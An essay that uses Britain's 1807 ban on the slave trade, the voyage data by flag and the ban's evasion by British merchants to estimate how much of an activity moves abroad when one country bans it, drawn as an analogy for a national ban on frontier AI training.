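# Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade and what it suggests about one country banning frontier AI development

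## What the 1807 Act banned and what it left untouched

The Atlantic slave trade shipped captive Africans to the Americas, where most of them worked on plantations. It began in the sixteenth century, and around 1800 Britain was its largest carrier. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade for British subjects and British ships. Ships under other flags carried on, and the trade ended only in 1867, after sixty years of British treaties, naval patrols and coercion.

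Those sixty years are evidence on how much of an activity reappears elsewhere when one country bans it. Some legislators and researchers now want their own country to stop the training of the most capable AI models, because they fear that people will misuse these systems or lose control of them. The standard reply is that developers in other countries would go ahead anyway. British politicians knew that argument well. In February 1805, according to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, an opponent of abolition told the Commons that if Britain gave up the trade "it would go into other hands". Enslaving people and training software are not comparable as acts, so the comparison here is limited to how a ban in one country affects activity in others.

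### Britain's position before the ban

Britain gave up a trade that it dominated and that was still growing. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) puts the British share of captives carried across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805 at 52 percent. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. *Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan, 2010) gives the colonies about 60 percent of the world's sugar over the first decade of the nineteenth century, and half of its coffee. Both works reject an older school's view that Britain abolished the trade because its Caribbean economy was already in decline, since the plantations were expanding right up to the vote.

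The Act would outlaw the business that used about half of the Atlantic slave trade's ships, crews and credit. It would also cut off the supply of new enslaved labourers to the plantations that produced more than half of the world's sugar. Both the slave trading and the sugar production could move elsewhere or be taken over by others.

### The Acts of 1806 and 1807

Parliament banned the trade in two steps. The first, *An Act to prevent the Importation of Slaves*, passed on 23 May 1806 and mostly took effect on 1 January 1807. It barred British subjects from supplying captives to foreign colonies and, outside a small licensed quota, to colonies that British forces had captured in the war with France. Abolitionists presented this as a war measure, arguing that British ships had been strengthening the plantations of rivals and of islands that Britain might hand back at the peace. Morgan estimates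 that the 1806 Act covered about three-quarters of all British slaving. According to Hansard, Lord Howick, the foreign secretary, gave a lower figure on 23 February 1807. He said that recent restrictions had removed four-sevenths of the capital in the trade, which left about 15,000 captives a year going to the older British colonies.

The drafters of the 1806 Act were trying to stop a banned trade from moving abroad. The Act barred British subjects from putting money, ships or goods into slaving voyages to foreign colonies, and from lending to or standing surety for people who did. The penalty was double the value of the stake, and any such loan was void. Anyone who insured such a voyage forfeited £500. Foreign slave ships could not fit out in British ports or load goods there to barter for captives. A British slave ship leaving for Africa had to put up a £1,000 bond, which its owners lost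 if it landed captives in foreign territory.

The *Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade* received royal assent on 25 March 1807 and took effect on 1 May. Any British subject, and anyone living in British territory, forfeited £100 for each captive they bought, sold or carried from Africa. Half went to the Crown and half to whoever informed and sued. The Crown also took the ship, with its guns and tackle. The captain, mate and surgeon were liable as well as the owner. An insurer owed £100 plus three times the premium. A ship that had lawfully cleared from Britain by 1 May could finish its voyage if it landed its captives in the West Indies by 1 March 1808.

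The £100 fine per captive was heavy. Howick estimated that £250,000 of capital brought in the remaining 15,000 captives a year, or about £17 each, so the fine was roughly six times the outlay. He wanted the trade to look small, but even if the capital was double his figure, as he himself allowed for caution, the fine was three times the outlay. The criminal penalty was much weaker. Slave trading was only a misdemeanour, whereas forging the certificate that entitled a captor to a bounty carried the death penalty.

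The Act did not free people already enslaved in the British colonies; Parliament did that in 1833. Owners could still buy and sell people within a colony and, with a licence, ship them from one British colony to another. When the navy took captives off an illegal ship, the Crown could enlist them as soldiers or sailors or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years.

The Act also did not apply to foreigners living outside British territory. On the high seas, a merchant ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, so a Portuguese owner who carried captives from Angola to Brazil in a Portuguese ship broke no British law. The navy could seize enemy ships as prizes only while the war lasted, and the Act offered naval crews up to £40 for each man they found captive on board. Ships under other flags had carried nearly half of the captives of 1791–1805, and Parliament did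 not outlaw that part of the trade in 1807.

### Leakage and its three channels

Leakage is the rise in an activity abroad that a ban at home causes, as a share of the fall at home:

leakage = (rise abroad caused by the ban) ÷ (fall at home)

Suppose a country whose farms produce 1,000 mink pelts a year bans mink farming. Foreign farms produced 400 pelts the year before the ban and 800 the year after, but growing demand would have raised their output to 500 even without the ban. The ban therefore caused a rise of 300, and leakage is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30 percent. World output is 800 pelts instead of 1,500.

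A cruder estimate divides the whole rise abroad, 400, by the fall at home to get 40 percent. This before-and-after ratio doesn't account for changes that would have happened without the ban. For the slave trade it is often the best anyone can calculate, because nobody can observe the Atlantic of 1820 without the British ban, but it is only a rough guide to leakage. At 100 percent leakage, a ban shifts the activity without reducing it. Leakage can also be negative, if the ban leads other countries to cut back too.

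The most visible way around a ban is to move the banned people, money or equipment to another jurisdiction. In the slave trade, this meant moving captains, ships and credit to another flag. General Gascoyne, a member for Liverpool, the main British slaving port, told the Commons in February 1807 that the Portuguese had already written to the town to engage captains and ships, merely because the previous Parliament had passed resolutions against the trade. Gascoyne opposed the bill and said only that he "understood" this to be the case, so his account is hearsay, but it describes the sort of move the 1806 Act was meant to block.

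A ban can shift trade to other countries through prices, even if nobody moves. When the largest buyer leaves a market, whatever it used to buy becomes cheaper or easier to get for the buyers who remain. British captains had been taking about half of the captives sold on the African coast. Once they stopped coming, African dealers had fewer ships to sell to, and one would expect Portuguese and Spanish captains to pay less and fill their holds sooner. One would also expect the trade goods and slaving vessels that British merchants no longer wanted to become cheaper or easier to get.

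Demand can also move to foreign producers. Europeans still wanted sugar after 1807, but British planters, cut off from new captives, found it harder to expand. Buyers turned to colonies that were still importing people, which gave planters there reason to import more. Kaufmann and Pape find that Britain's share of world sugar output fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850, though the emancipation of 1833 accounts for part of that fall.

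The three channels differ in how much a national law can control them. Parliament could punish a Liverpool merchant who invested in a Spanish slaving voyage, if he was caught. It had no similar power over a Cuban planter who paid less for captives because the British had stopped bidding. A country can keep the foreign product out of its own market, but it can't stop people in other countries from buying it.

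### What Parliament expected

Ministers and their opponents argued at length about what is now called leakage, the shift of a banned activity to other countries. Hansard records forecasts at both extremes in the Lords on 4 February 1807. Lord Grenville, the prime minister, said that no other country then had the capital to support the trade, so a British withdrawal would abolish it altogether, which is a forecast of almost no leakage. Lord Eldon, a former lord chancellor, did not believe that the bill would reduce the transport of captives or save a single person, which amounts to a forecast of 100 percent leakage.

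The next day Grenville gave his reasons in the speech reprinted as *Slave Trade Abolition Bill* (2021). Sweden had never taken part in the trade, he said, and the war had left France and Spain unable to carry it on. That left Portugal, which he argued had no capital and would have nowhere to sell captives, because Britain had closed its own islands to the trade, was blockading the French ones and could keep captives out of the Spanish ones. Most of this argument held only while the war lasted, and his list of possible markets left out Brazil, which was Portugal's own colony.

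Grenville also had an answer that did not depend on any forecast. If taking part was wrong, he argued, it was no excuse that others would probably do it instead, just as a man may not rob a traveller because he knows that bandits are waiting further along the road. Eldon's complaint that the bill abolished only the British part of the trade got a similar reply, that a partial good was still worth doing. One can accept this and still ask how large the partial good would be.

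Howick was more cautious in the Commons. He doubted that a general abolition would follow even if peace came the next day, but hoped that France might be ashamed to be outdone, and that Portugal, whose trade he put at less than a sixth of Britain's, might give it up once it stood alone. He also noted that the objection was circular, since every slaving country could excuse itself by pointing at the others. Sir Charles Pole, an admiral, warned that the enemy would take up the trade at once and use it to build its navy, and proposed delaying the ban until 1812. Hansard for 6 March records that members voted him down by 175 to 17. One supporter of the bill, Sir Thomas Turton, was content to leave the guilt of the trade to the French.

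Denmark and the United States, both minor carriers, also acted against the slave trade. Denmark decreed in 1792 that its trade would end on 1 January 1803. Morgan writes that the Danish authorities were convinced that Britain and France would soon abolish their trades and then pressure the smaller slaving nations, and they preferred to move first. Britain took another fifteen years. The United States Congress passed its *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves* three weeks before the British act became law. It barred imports from 1 January 1808 but did little about American ships carrying captives elsewhere.

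In 1806 Parliament had also asked the king to approach foreign powers about a joint abolition. By January 1807, according to Hansard, Lord Hawkesbury was asking the government whether it had acted on that request, and the ban went ahead without such an agreement. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that other countries did not follow as quickly as the British had expected, that governments that did agree to stop the trade often failed to enforce the ban, and that slavers changed flags.

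### What training a frontier model involves

A modern ban would target a very different activity, the development of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Today's are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them or more. The developer starts with random parameters and a huge collection of text, computer code and images. Software shows the network a passage, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, people or automatic checks grade the results, and the software adjusts the parameters to make well-graded behaviour more likely.

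This computation is called a training run. It can last weeks or months and use many thousands of specialised chips, which draw as much electricity as a town. The chips and computing time are together called compute. Developers use a good deal of it on smaller experiments before they commit to a large run, so a ban on only the final run would leave much of the work lawful. They also need a fairly small number of experienced researchers and engineers, and investors willing to put in large sums before there is anything to sell.

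A finished training run produces a file of parameters. Some developers keep that file secret and sell access to the model over the internet, which customers abroad can buy as easily as customers at home. Others publish the file, making the model "open-weight". Anyone with enough chips, in any country, can then copy the file and run the model without repeating the training.

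## Where the slave trade went after 1807, counted by flag

In 1807 Grenville predicted that the slave trade would collapse once Britain left it, and Eldon predicted that it would continue at full size. Historians can now check both predictions against SlaveVoyages, a public database of records from some 36,000 slaving voyages. The table gives the database's *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* estimates of how many captives ships took on board in Africa. These estimates include the roughly one in eight who died at sea and people whom the British navy later took off captured ships.

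| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 | 1851–1866 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Brazil | 673,167 | 1,160,601 | 1,299,969 | 9,309 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6,415 | 168,087 | 400,728 | 215,824 |
| Great Britain | 748,612 | 283,959 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 433,061 | 135,815 | 68,074 | 0 |
| United States | 67,443 | 109,545 | 1,850 | 476 |
| Netherlands | 40,773 | 2,669 | 357 | 0 |
| Denmark and Baltic states | 39,199 | 16,316 | 0 | 0 |
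| All flags | 2,008,670 | 1,876,992 | 1,770,978 | 225,609 |

Eldon's prediction was much closer than Grenville's. In 1826–1850, with no British ships in the trade, the total number of people carried was only 12 percent lower than in 1776–1800. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried nearly twice as many as in the earlier period, and Spanish ships went from carrying almost no one to carrying the second-largest number. The trade did not shrink drastically until after 1850, when Brazil began to enforce its own ban on importing enslaved people.

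British merchants also left the trade at a high point. British ships must have carried nearly all of the 283,959 people in the British row for 1801–1825 before the ban took full effect. That is about 40,000 a year, compared with 30,000 a year in the previous quarter-century.

Twenty-five-year totals are too coarse to show what happened just after the ban. *The Economics of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (Gwyn, 1992), a review of the historian David Eltis's 1987 book, gives the book's yearly averages for arrivals in the Americas under all flags: 77,000 in the 1790s, 60,900 in 1801–1810, 53,400 in 1811–1820 and 59,500 in the 1820s. By these figures, the trade fell by almost a third between the 1790s and the 1810s, then recovered only a little in the 1820s.

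Researchers have since found many more voyages, and the recovery now looks much stronger. Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, estimates that over 80,000 captives a year left Africa in 1821–1830, close to his figure of 85,000 a year for the 1790s. Deaths at sea explain about half of the gap between his two figures for the 1820s, and revised estimates explain the rest.

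### How historians arrive at the numbers

The estimates involve two rounds of inference. The first fills gaps in the records of known voyages. SlaveVoyages (2008), the database's guide to its own methods, reports that counts of people embarked survive for only 8,285 voyages, and counts of people landed for 18,346. Where only the landing count survives, the editors calculate the number embarked using the average death rate for that part of the African coast, which ranges from 9 percent for the Windward Coast to almost 20 percent for South-east Africa. Where neither count survives, they use the average count for ships of the same rig and period or, failing that, the same place of trade.

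The second round allows for voyages that left no trace. In *Comments on Manning, Zhang, and Yi's "Volume and Direction of the Atlantic Slave Trade"*, Eltis and Lachance (2015) explain that they judge how complete each country's records are in each period and scale up the counts to match. British records are very good, and the database probably holds more than 95 percent of the voyages that left British ports. Portuguese and Brazilian records are thinner, so that row contains more guesswork. For some regions, the editors use published series that they consider more accurate than their own voyage data (SlaveVoyages, *The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database*).

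The overall total seems fairly secure. Eltis and Lachance estimate 12.5 million people. In a reply to three researchers who applied a different statistical method to the same voyages, they say that method gives 12.2 million, though they also think the researchers entered some of the data wrongly.

The data on flags are less reliable. Surviving sources state the flag of about three-quarters of the voyages, and the editors infer the flag of another 7,364 from the context or from the name of the owner or captain. British courts could condemn slave ships flying the Portuguese flag from 1839 and the Brazilian flag from 1845, and many slavers responded by sailing without registration papers. Other ships carried papers from a country other than their owners' own, as when British and American owners used Portuguese and Spanish papers after 1807. The editors think such cases account for less than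 1 percent of the ships in the database, but the database spans three and a half centuries, and the share could be much higher in the decades after the ban.

Past revisions suggest how far off the counts by flag could be. Eltis (2001), in the supplement to *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, estimated that Portuguese ships carried 154,200 people in 1851–1867 and Spanish ships 23,400. The current estimates are 9,309 for the Portuguese and Brazilian flags and 215,824 for the Spanish flag. The combined total has changed much less, from about 178,000 to 225,000, so it is safer to use than either figure alone.

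Britain's share of the trade in 1776–1800 is 37 percent in the table, well below the 52 percent that Kaufmann and Pape give for 1791–1805. Most of the difference comes from the choice of years. The longer period begins during the American War of Independence, which disrupted British slaving, and includes the 1780s, when French ships were still supplying Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), their largest market. The French trade collapsed after the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and France went to war with Britain in 1793, and Britain's share of the remaining trade rose. Revisions to the data explain less of the difference, since the British share for 1776–1800 was already 39 percent in Eltis's 2001 figures.

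### The before-and-after ratio

The table allows a comparison between the last full quarter-century of the British trade, 1776–1800, and the first without any of it, 1826–1850:

fall under the British flag: 748,612 − 0 = 748,612

rise under all other flags: 1,770,978 − 1,260,058 = 510,920

before-and-after ratio: 510,920 ÷ 748,612 = 68 percent

The number of captives carried under the Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish flags rose by 1,021,115, from 679,582 to 1,700,697, which is 136 percent of the British fall. The ratio for all non-British flags combined is lower because the French, American, Dutch and Danish trades together fell by 510,195. The estimates of 2001 give somewhat lower ratios, 120 percent for the three flags and 60 percent for all non-British flags.

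Neither ratio measures leakage, because much else changed between the two periods. The smaller trades shrank for separate reasons. France lost Saint-Domingue, and Denmark and the United States had passed their own bans. Morgan notes that most Southern planters favoured the American ban. The 68 percent figure subtracts these declines from the Portuguese and Spanish rise, as if the British ban had caused them. The 136 percent figure ignores them, although Portuguese and Spanish ships were replacing French ships as well as British ones. Dividing the Portuguese and Spanish rise by the combined decline under all five flags that withdrew gives 81 percent (1,021,115 ÷ 1,258,807). This is a fairer comparison, but it can't separate the effect of Britain's withdrawal from the effect of the other four.

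Growing demand makes all these ratios too high. Portuguese and Brazilian embarkations had already risen by 27 percent between 1751–1775 and 1776–1800, and Eltis dates the start of the Brazilian coffee and sugar boom to the end of the eighteenth century. If embarkations had kept growing by 27 percent per quarter-century, they would have reached about 1.09 million in 1826–1850 without any British ban. The actual figure was 1.30 million, so only a third of the increase since 1776–1800 lies above that trend. This is a rough estimate of how much of the rise might have happened anyway, because the trend is based on growth over a single quarter-century.

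Peace alone would probably also have helped foreign slavers. The main maritime powers were at war with one another in more than half of the years from 1776 to 1800, whereas 1826–1850 was almost entirely peaceful.

Decades of British diplomacy and naval patrols work in the opposite direction. Gwyn estimates that the navy freed 152,000 people between 1808 and 1867, a period in which slavers shipped 2.7 million from Africa. The table still includes those 152,000, because they had already embarked, but the risk of capture must have deterred some voyages. The figures for 1826–1850 therefore show the trade that remained after both a ban and a long campaign to enforce it on other countries. Without that campaign, more of the trade would presumably have continued under other flags.

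These corrections are large and point in different directions, so I would not replace the 68 percent with a more precise-looking number. The ratios are good enough to reject Grenville's forecast of almost no leakage, but not to tell whether the ban lost half of its effect or nearly all of it.

### Two trades, north and south of the equator

How much of the Portuguese and Brazilian growth belongs in the sum depends on whether British and Portuguese slavers had served the same market. Eltis argues that they mostly had not. Atlantic winds and currents circulate clockwise north of the equator and anticlockwise south of it, and sailing ships had to follow them. In the northern system, merchants based in Europe, with the English in the lead, carried people mainly from West Africa to the Caribbean and North America. In the southern system, merchants in Brazilian ports ran a trade between Angola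 and Brazil under the Portuguese flag. The two trades overlapped a little, since Brazilian ships also bought captives in the Bight of Benin, on the coast of today's Togo, Benin and western Nigeria, and northern Europeans bought some in northern Angola.

In an article for a journal issue that Miller (2009) introduced, Eltis argues that the British and American laws of 1807 affected only the northern trade. By the 1820s the total trade had almost returned to its late eighteenth-century peak, but the southern trade now made up most of it.

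The southern merchants did not need British help to start. *New World Slave Traders and the Problem of Trade Goods* shows that they had long since solved the trade's hardest problem, finding goods that African sellers would accept. Sellers usually wanted a particular mixture of cloth, manufactures and spirits, which varied along the coast, and they discounted the goods of captains who brought the wrong one. Brazilian merchants had their own tobacco and cane spirit, to which they added imported Indian cloth and, after 1807, Lancashire cotton. The industry in Brazil had been financing and supplying its own voyages since the seventeenth century, which Grenville overlooked when he thought that Portugal lacked the capital.

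Cuba fits leakage better. British and American ships had supplied most of its captives before 1808, and Cuban merchants began to send out ships in large numbers only after both countries had withdrawn. If the southern trade would have grown regardless, and only the Spanish flag replaced British trade, the before-and-after ratio is 394,313 ÷ 748,612, or 53 percent. Under all flags except the Portuguese and Brazilian, embarkations fell by 65 percent between 1776–1800 and 1826–1850. On that reading, the laws of 1807 and the efforts that followed greatly reduced the trade they could reach.

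The separation was not complete, however. David Gordon, a historian of central Africa writing in the same issue, argues that British efforts in the north at first shifted the trade to ports in south-central Africa, which would make part of the southern growth leakage. A Portuguese flag also did not always mean a ship was bound for Brazil, since slavers could easily change their papers. The 53 percent is therefore closer to a lower bound than a best guess, at least before allowing for growing demand in Cuba.

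### Was the trade almost unabated?

Kaufmann and Pape's figures show the trade falling by about a third, from 771,000 people in the 1790s to an average of 525,000 a decade from 1811 to 1850, though they judge that it "continued almost unabated" after 1807. The newer SlaveVoyages estimates fit that description better, with 708,000 people a decade leaving Africa in 1826–1850, compared with 803,000 a decade in 1776–1800.

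Demand for labour in the Americas grew strongly after 1807. Eltis argues that without the campaign against the slave trade, much of the large nineteenth-century migration there might well have consisted of enslaved Africans, most of them on American and British ships. In his 2007 essay he extends the argument to most of the millions who crossed the Atlantic between 1820 and 1920, a group made up mainly of free Europeans. If he is right, a trade that held its old level would have been far smaller than it could have been.

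There is decent evidence that the slave trade would have been larger without suppression. According to Gwyn, slave prices in the Americas peaked in 1846–1850 at 250 percent above their level of 1815–1820, so planters were willing to pay much more than before for the people slavers did land. Trinidad and Demerara (now part of Guyana), both British colonies, had more unused arable land than land planted with sugar. In his 1987 book, Eltis estimates that British Caribbean sugar output in 1824–1833 would have been 24 percent higher if planters had been free to move enslaved workers there. He doubts that Cuba could have risen as it did against that competition.

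It is harder to say how many more people slavers would have shipped. As Eltis acknowledges, African sellers could not have supplied unlimited numbers at any price. Some European migrants would also have come whatever happened to the slave trade. His comparison removes the whole British campaign, including the diplomacy and the pressure of opinion, so we can't use it to estimate what the Act of 1807 would have achieved alone. Kaufmann and Pape's observation is compatible with Eltis's argument, because the trade could stay near its old size, mostly under other flags, and still be much smaller than it would have been without the campaign.

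Eltis's latest book, *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2024), strengthens the first half of his case, that the southern trade was independent. In it he maintains that the Portuguese were the leading slave traders, that voyages straight to Africa and back were more common than the triangular route through Europe, and that two-thirds of all captives went to Spanish and Portuguese America. An admiring review by History Reclaimed, a group of scholars who campaign against what they regard as propaganda in history, reports that he confines Britain's dominance to 1730–1800, and that even then the Portuguese were not far behind. A passage reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2025) describes the Portuguese and Spanish as both the founders of the system and the last to leave it. In SlaveVoyages' totals for 1501–1866, the Portuguese and Brazilian flags account for 47 percent of all people embarked and the British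 flag for 26 percent. When Britain withdrew, the Portuguese already had an older trade with its own ports, goods and customers.

### Prices on the African coast

If the ban lowered the price of captives, the drop should have appeared where British captains had been buying. *British Abolition and its Impact on Slave Prices Along the Atlantic Coast* (Lovejoy and Richardson 1995) tests this with African slave prices from 1783 to 1850, corrected for changes in the prices of the goods buyers paid with. Between 1807 and 1820, real prices fell sharply in West Africa but held steady in West Central Africa, which supplied most of Brazil's captives. After 1820 prices rose strongly in both regions, and from 1830 to 1850 they were generally close to the levels of 1783–1807.

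Prices fell in West Africa, as expected from the price channel. The steady prices further south also support Eltis's view that there were two separate trades, because if buyers had been able to move freely between the two coasts, lower prices on one would have pulled down prices on the other. Several things limited that movement. Merchants had to load goods for a particular African region and often could not sell them anywhere else. Three treaties between 1810 and 1817 restricted Portuguese slavers to the coast south of the equator. Gwyn writes that British captains had dominated the Bight of Biafra, in today's south-eastern Nigeria, for so long that others could not easily take their place.

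Some buyers got around these obstacles. From 1815, slave ships arriving in Bahia, in north-eastern Brazil, usually reported loading at Cabinda or Malembo, south of the equator, where the treaties still allowed the trade. British officials were convinced that the ships had really gone to the Bight of Benin as before. If so, the records overstate the move south, and more buyers took advantage of low West African prices than the port figures suggest. Another article in the 2009 issue finds that British action on the central coast of Ghana also pushed the export trade east of the Volta River, where European efforts to stop it were weaker.

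Prices recovered after 1820, which suggests that the discount disappeared as other buyers replaced the British. Some of those buyers were African, so their purchases don't appear in the table of Atlantic voyages.

### Wars and slavery within Africa

The British ban also affected people whom no ship ever carried. Fenske and Kala (2017), in *1807*, an economics paper, asked whether it led to more wars between Africans. They took a list of African conflicts that killed at least 32 people in battle, gave each one a position on the map, and divided the continent into two regions. The first lay within 1,000 kilometres of a port that had sent captives across the Atlantic. The second, for comparison, lay between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away. They then counted the conflicts between Africans in each region in each year, and fitted this equation:

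conflicts = β₀ + β₁(after 1807 × near a port) + β₂(near a port) + β₃(after 1807) + β₄(year) + error

β₁ is the number of extra conflicts per year near the ports after 1807, beyond any change that the two regions shared. Estimates range from 1.5 to 2, depending on the specification and on how many years are included on each side of 1807 (15 to 40). The average before 1807 was about one conflict a year, so the increase was very large, and it lasted for decades.

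The result held when Fenske and Kala moved the boundary between the regions, dropped South Africa and the zone of the West African jihads, or excluded conflicts close to the routes of European explorers, who might have made more wars known to historians. When they tested other years as the date of the break, they found a significant jump only for years close to 1807. Wars between Africans and Europeans showed no similar jump. The comparison still can't separate the effect of Britain's ban from that of anything else that changed near the ports at the time, and Fenske and Kala themselves count the American ban on slave imports in 1808 as part of the shock.

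Conflict rose in West Africa, and rose more in West Central and South-east Africa. Slave exports from these southern regions grew after a brief dip, and Fenske and Kala argue that people met the new demand by capturing others in war. In West Africa exports fell, and rulers who had lived off the trade used force to hold on to power. The state of Asante, in today's Ghana, lost between £200,000 and £400,000 a year in imports. It raised taxes and tried to tighten its monopoly on trade. The rise in conflict was smaller in areas suited to oil crops such as palm, where people had something else to sell to Europeans.

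Captives whom West African dealers no longer sold to ships often stayed enslaved nearby. In Asante, the end of exports made slaves cheap enough for commoners to own, and armies and farms across the region took in more slaves. By the end of the nineteenth century, enslaved people made up 18 to 35 percent of the population in several parts of West Africa, according to the historical work that Fenske and Kala draw on.

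## British merchants and money under foreign flags

The SlaveVoyages estimates show no captives leaving Africa under the British flag in 1826–1850. But a ship's flag does not show who owned it, who lent money for the voyage or where its cargo of cloth and guns came from, so British merchants could keep some of the business under foreign flags.

### How British slavers disguised their ships

Slave traders had time to prepare, because Parliament took about twenty years to pass the ban. Their first ruses began within days of the 1807 Act taking effect, according to History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade*. On 15 June 1810 Henry Brougham, an abolitionist lawyer and MP, described the usual method of evasion in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*.

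Slave ships left Liverpool as if to buy gold dust and ivory. The hull and most of the cargo suited either trade, and the crew hid the few goods that only slavers carried. Once a ship was clear of the Channel, carpenters put up the platforms and bulkheads that turned the hold into a slave deck. Some of the sailors, and often the master, were Portuguese, which helped the ship pass as foreign. An old slaving captain sailed as a kind of supercargo, the owners' agent on board, and knew how to deal with anyone who stopped the ship.

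Some owners fitted out slave ships in London instead of going to Liverpool. English merchants were preparing the *Comercio de Rio* on the Thames, less than two miles from Parliament, to carry about 800 people to Brazil. Its stores included 55 dozen padlocks, 93 pairs of handcuffs and 197 leg shackles. The Court of Exchequer condemned the ship early in 1810.

Some British merchants gave their ships a full foreign identity. In March 1811 Brougham told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the navy had stopped the *Marquis Romana* with 109 captives on board, and that it was really the English ship *Prince William*. Two supposedly Spanish ships, the *Gallicia* and the *Palafox*, were the *Queen Charlotte* and the *Mohawk*, whose owners lived in Britain. The navy was about to release them when one of the masters revealed the truth in a deposition. A captain named George Woodbine used the name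 Giorgio Mandesilva for the voyage.

Spanish and Portuguese ship's papers were the useful ones because those countries still allowed the trade. American papers must have become much less useful in July 1810, when judges in London upheld the seizure of an American slaver, the *Amedie*. They ruled that an owner who wanted captives back had to show that his own country's law let him own them.

British planters also received captives from Spanish slavers that waited near the mouth of the Orinoco. Planters from Berbice, in today's Guyana, sent boats along the coast to pick up sixty or seventy people at a time.

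### Why fines were too weak

Brougham put the cost of carrying 800 people to America at about £20,000 and the sale price at £100 each:

profit if the voyage succeeds: £80,000 − £20,000 = £60,000

loss if the authorities take the ship: up to £20,000

On these figures, an owner who lost three ships completely and got a fourth through broke even. The 1807 Act had banned insurance for such voyages, but slave traders could insure themselves by keeping three or four ships out at once.

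This arithmetic leaves out the fine of £100 per captive, which would have added £80,000 to the cost of a capture. If courts had collected it every time, owners would have broken even only if five of every eight voyages got through. But the fine came to little when officers seized a ship before it reached Africa, and an owner who hid behind a Spanish name was hard to sue. Brougham said that slavers laughed at the "two-penny penalty" and asked Parliament to make slave trading a felony. He pointed out that people could already be transported to a penal colony for stealing oysters.

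Spreading money over several ships protects an owner against fines but makes prison more likely. If the navy catches one slaver in three, an owner with four ships has an 80 percent chance of at least one capture, compared with 33 percent for an owner with one ship. If a capture costs only money, profits from the other three ships can cover the loss. But if the owner can be transported to Australia for it, each extra ship adds to the danger, at least when investigators can trace the ship to its owner.

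### The Felony Act of 1811

Parliament passed Brougham's bill, now known as the Slave Trade Felony Act, on 14 May 1811 (reprinted in *Legislation on the slave trade*, an online collection of the Acts). It made it a felony for British subjects, and anyone in British territory, to carry captives, fit out or hire out a slave ship, or serve on one as captain, mate, surgeon or supercargo. Courts could transport offenders for up to fourteen years or sentence them to three to five years' hard labour. Insurers and ordinary sailors faced up to two years in prison.

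The Act also covered some of the tricks that Brougham had described, such as working through agents and moving captives from one ship to another at sea. A sailor who informed on the owner or officers within three months of reaching port, and then testified, escaped punishment. This was a serious threat to owners and officers, because everyone on a slave ship knew what the voyage was for.

The *Slave Trade Act, 1824* made it piracy, then a capital crime, for British subjects to carry captives on the high seas. The *Slave Trade Act, 1843* applied the 1824 law to British subjects wherever they lived, so a British merchant could no longer escape it by moving to Havana. Offences outside British colonies were still hard to prove, because the 1843 Act let judges overseas take evidence for trials in London only about offences in the colonies.

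### How far British ownership faded

Most British owners had probably left the trade before it became a felony. When Brougham introduced the felony bill, he said that the illegal trade was far smaller than the old one and that shipowners had moved their capital elsewhere. Another MP, Joseph Barham, feared that the illegal trade would soon exceed the old one. Brougham had better evidence, including letters from officials in Sierra Leone, the British colony in West Africa where the navy took captured slave ships. The judge there had counted 1,091 captives brought before his court since March 1809, whereas British ships had carried about 40,000 people a year just before the ban. His count is only a minimum, since Britain had never kept more than two warships on the African coast.

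The fines, the forfeitures and the loss of lawful insurance seem to have driven out ordinary merchants within four years, and the Felony Act was aimed at those still willing to take the risk. Nobody knows how many of them it stopped, because owners who hid behind false papers left few records.

The best later evidence comes from a Commons committee that investigated British trade with West Africa in 1842. *Trial of Pedro de Zulueta, jun., on a Charge of Slave Trading* (Zulueta and Gurney, 1844) reprints its report. The committee found no evidence that any British merchant in the West African trade owned, equipped or shared in the profits of a slave ship. This finding is more credible because the committee heard from naval officers who were eager to expose British involvement. But the committee looked mainly at the coast north of the equator, and its finding did not cover British subjects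 who had settled in Cuba or Brazil.

Eltis's account allows for more hidden British owners. Gwyn, summarising Eltis's 1987 book, writes that some British shippers at first kept supplying Cuba and Brazil illegally, and that some British subjects moved abroad to stay in the business. He also lists sending out wholly or partly British-owned ships under false Spanish or Portuguese flags among the most common practices, but gives no numbers.

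Marika Sherwood, a historian of Africans in Britain, argues in *Britain, slavery and the trade in enslaved Africans* that Britain went on building, financing, insuring and partly crewing slave ships because nobody enforced the Acts at home. Britons could have done most of this for foreign-owned voyages, so her argument is compatible with a steep fall in British ownership.

### British goods and credit

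The 1842 committee accepted that British merchants gave the slave trade "very considerable facilities" by selling goods that slavers exchanged for captives. Some sold directly on the African coast. Others sold to merchants in Cuba and Brazil, who sent the goods to Africa in their own slave ships.

By 1842 more of the goods were probably going straight to Africa. Britain had persuaded other countries to accept equipment clauses, treaty terms that allowed courts to condemn a ship for carrying slaving gear even with no captives on board. Slavers could no longer wait safely off the coast, so they had their trade goods delivered in separate, innocent-looking ships.

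British officials sometimes helped too. In 1839 the colonial secretary learned that a British merchant, who was also a magistrate, had sold goods to a Spanish slaver at Cape Coast, a British settlement in today's Ghana. The governor there did not think he had the power to stop such sales. In Sierra Leone, the court that condemned slave ships auctioned them, often for half their value, and slave dealers could buy them.

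Slave traders also continued to use credit from London. A merchant could pay with a bill, a written order for a London firm to pay a certain sum. Pedro Blanco, whom British officials call "notorious" in the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1843*, traded in slaves at the Gallinas, a river mouth south-east of the colony. He drew bills on Zulueta & Co., a Spanish family firm in London, and some of them ended up with merchants in Sierra Leone, so a slave trader could buy goods in a British colony with bills payable in London. In 1806 Parliament had banned loans for slaving voyages to foreign colonies, but according to Gwyn it never made it illegal to accept a slave trader's bills.

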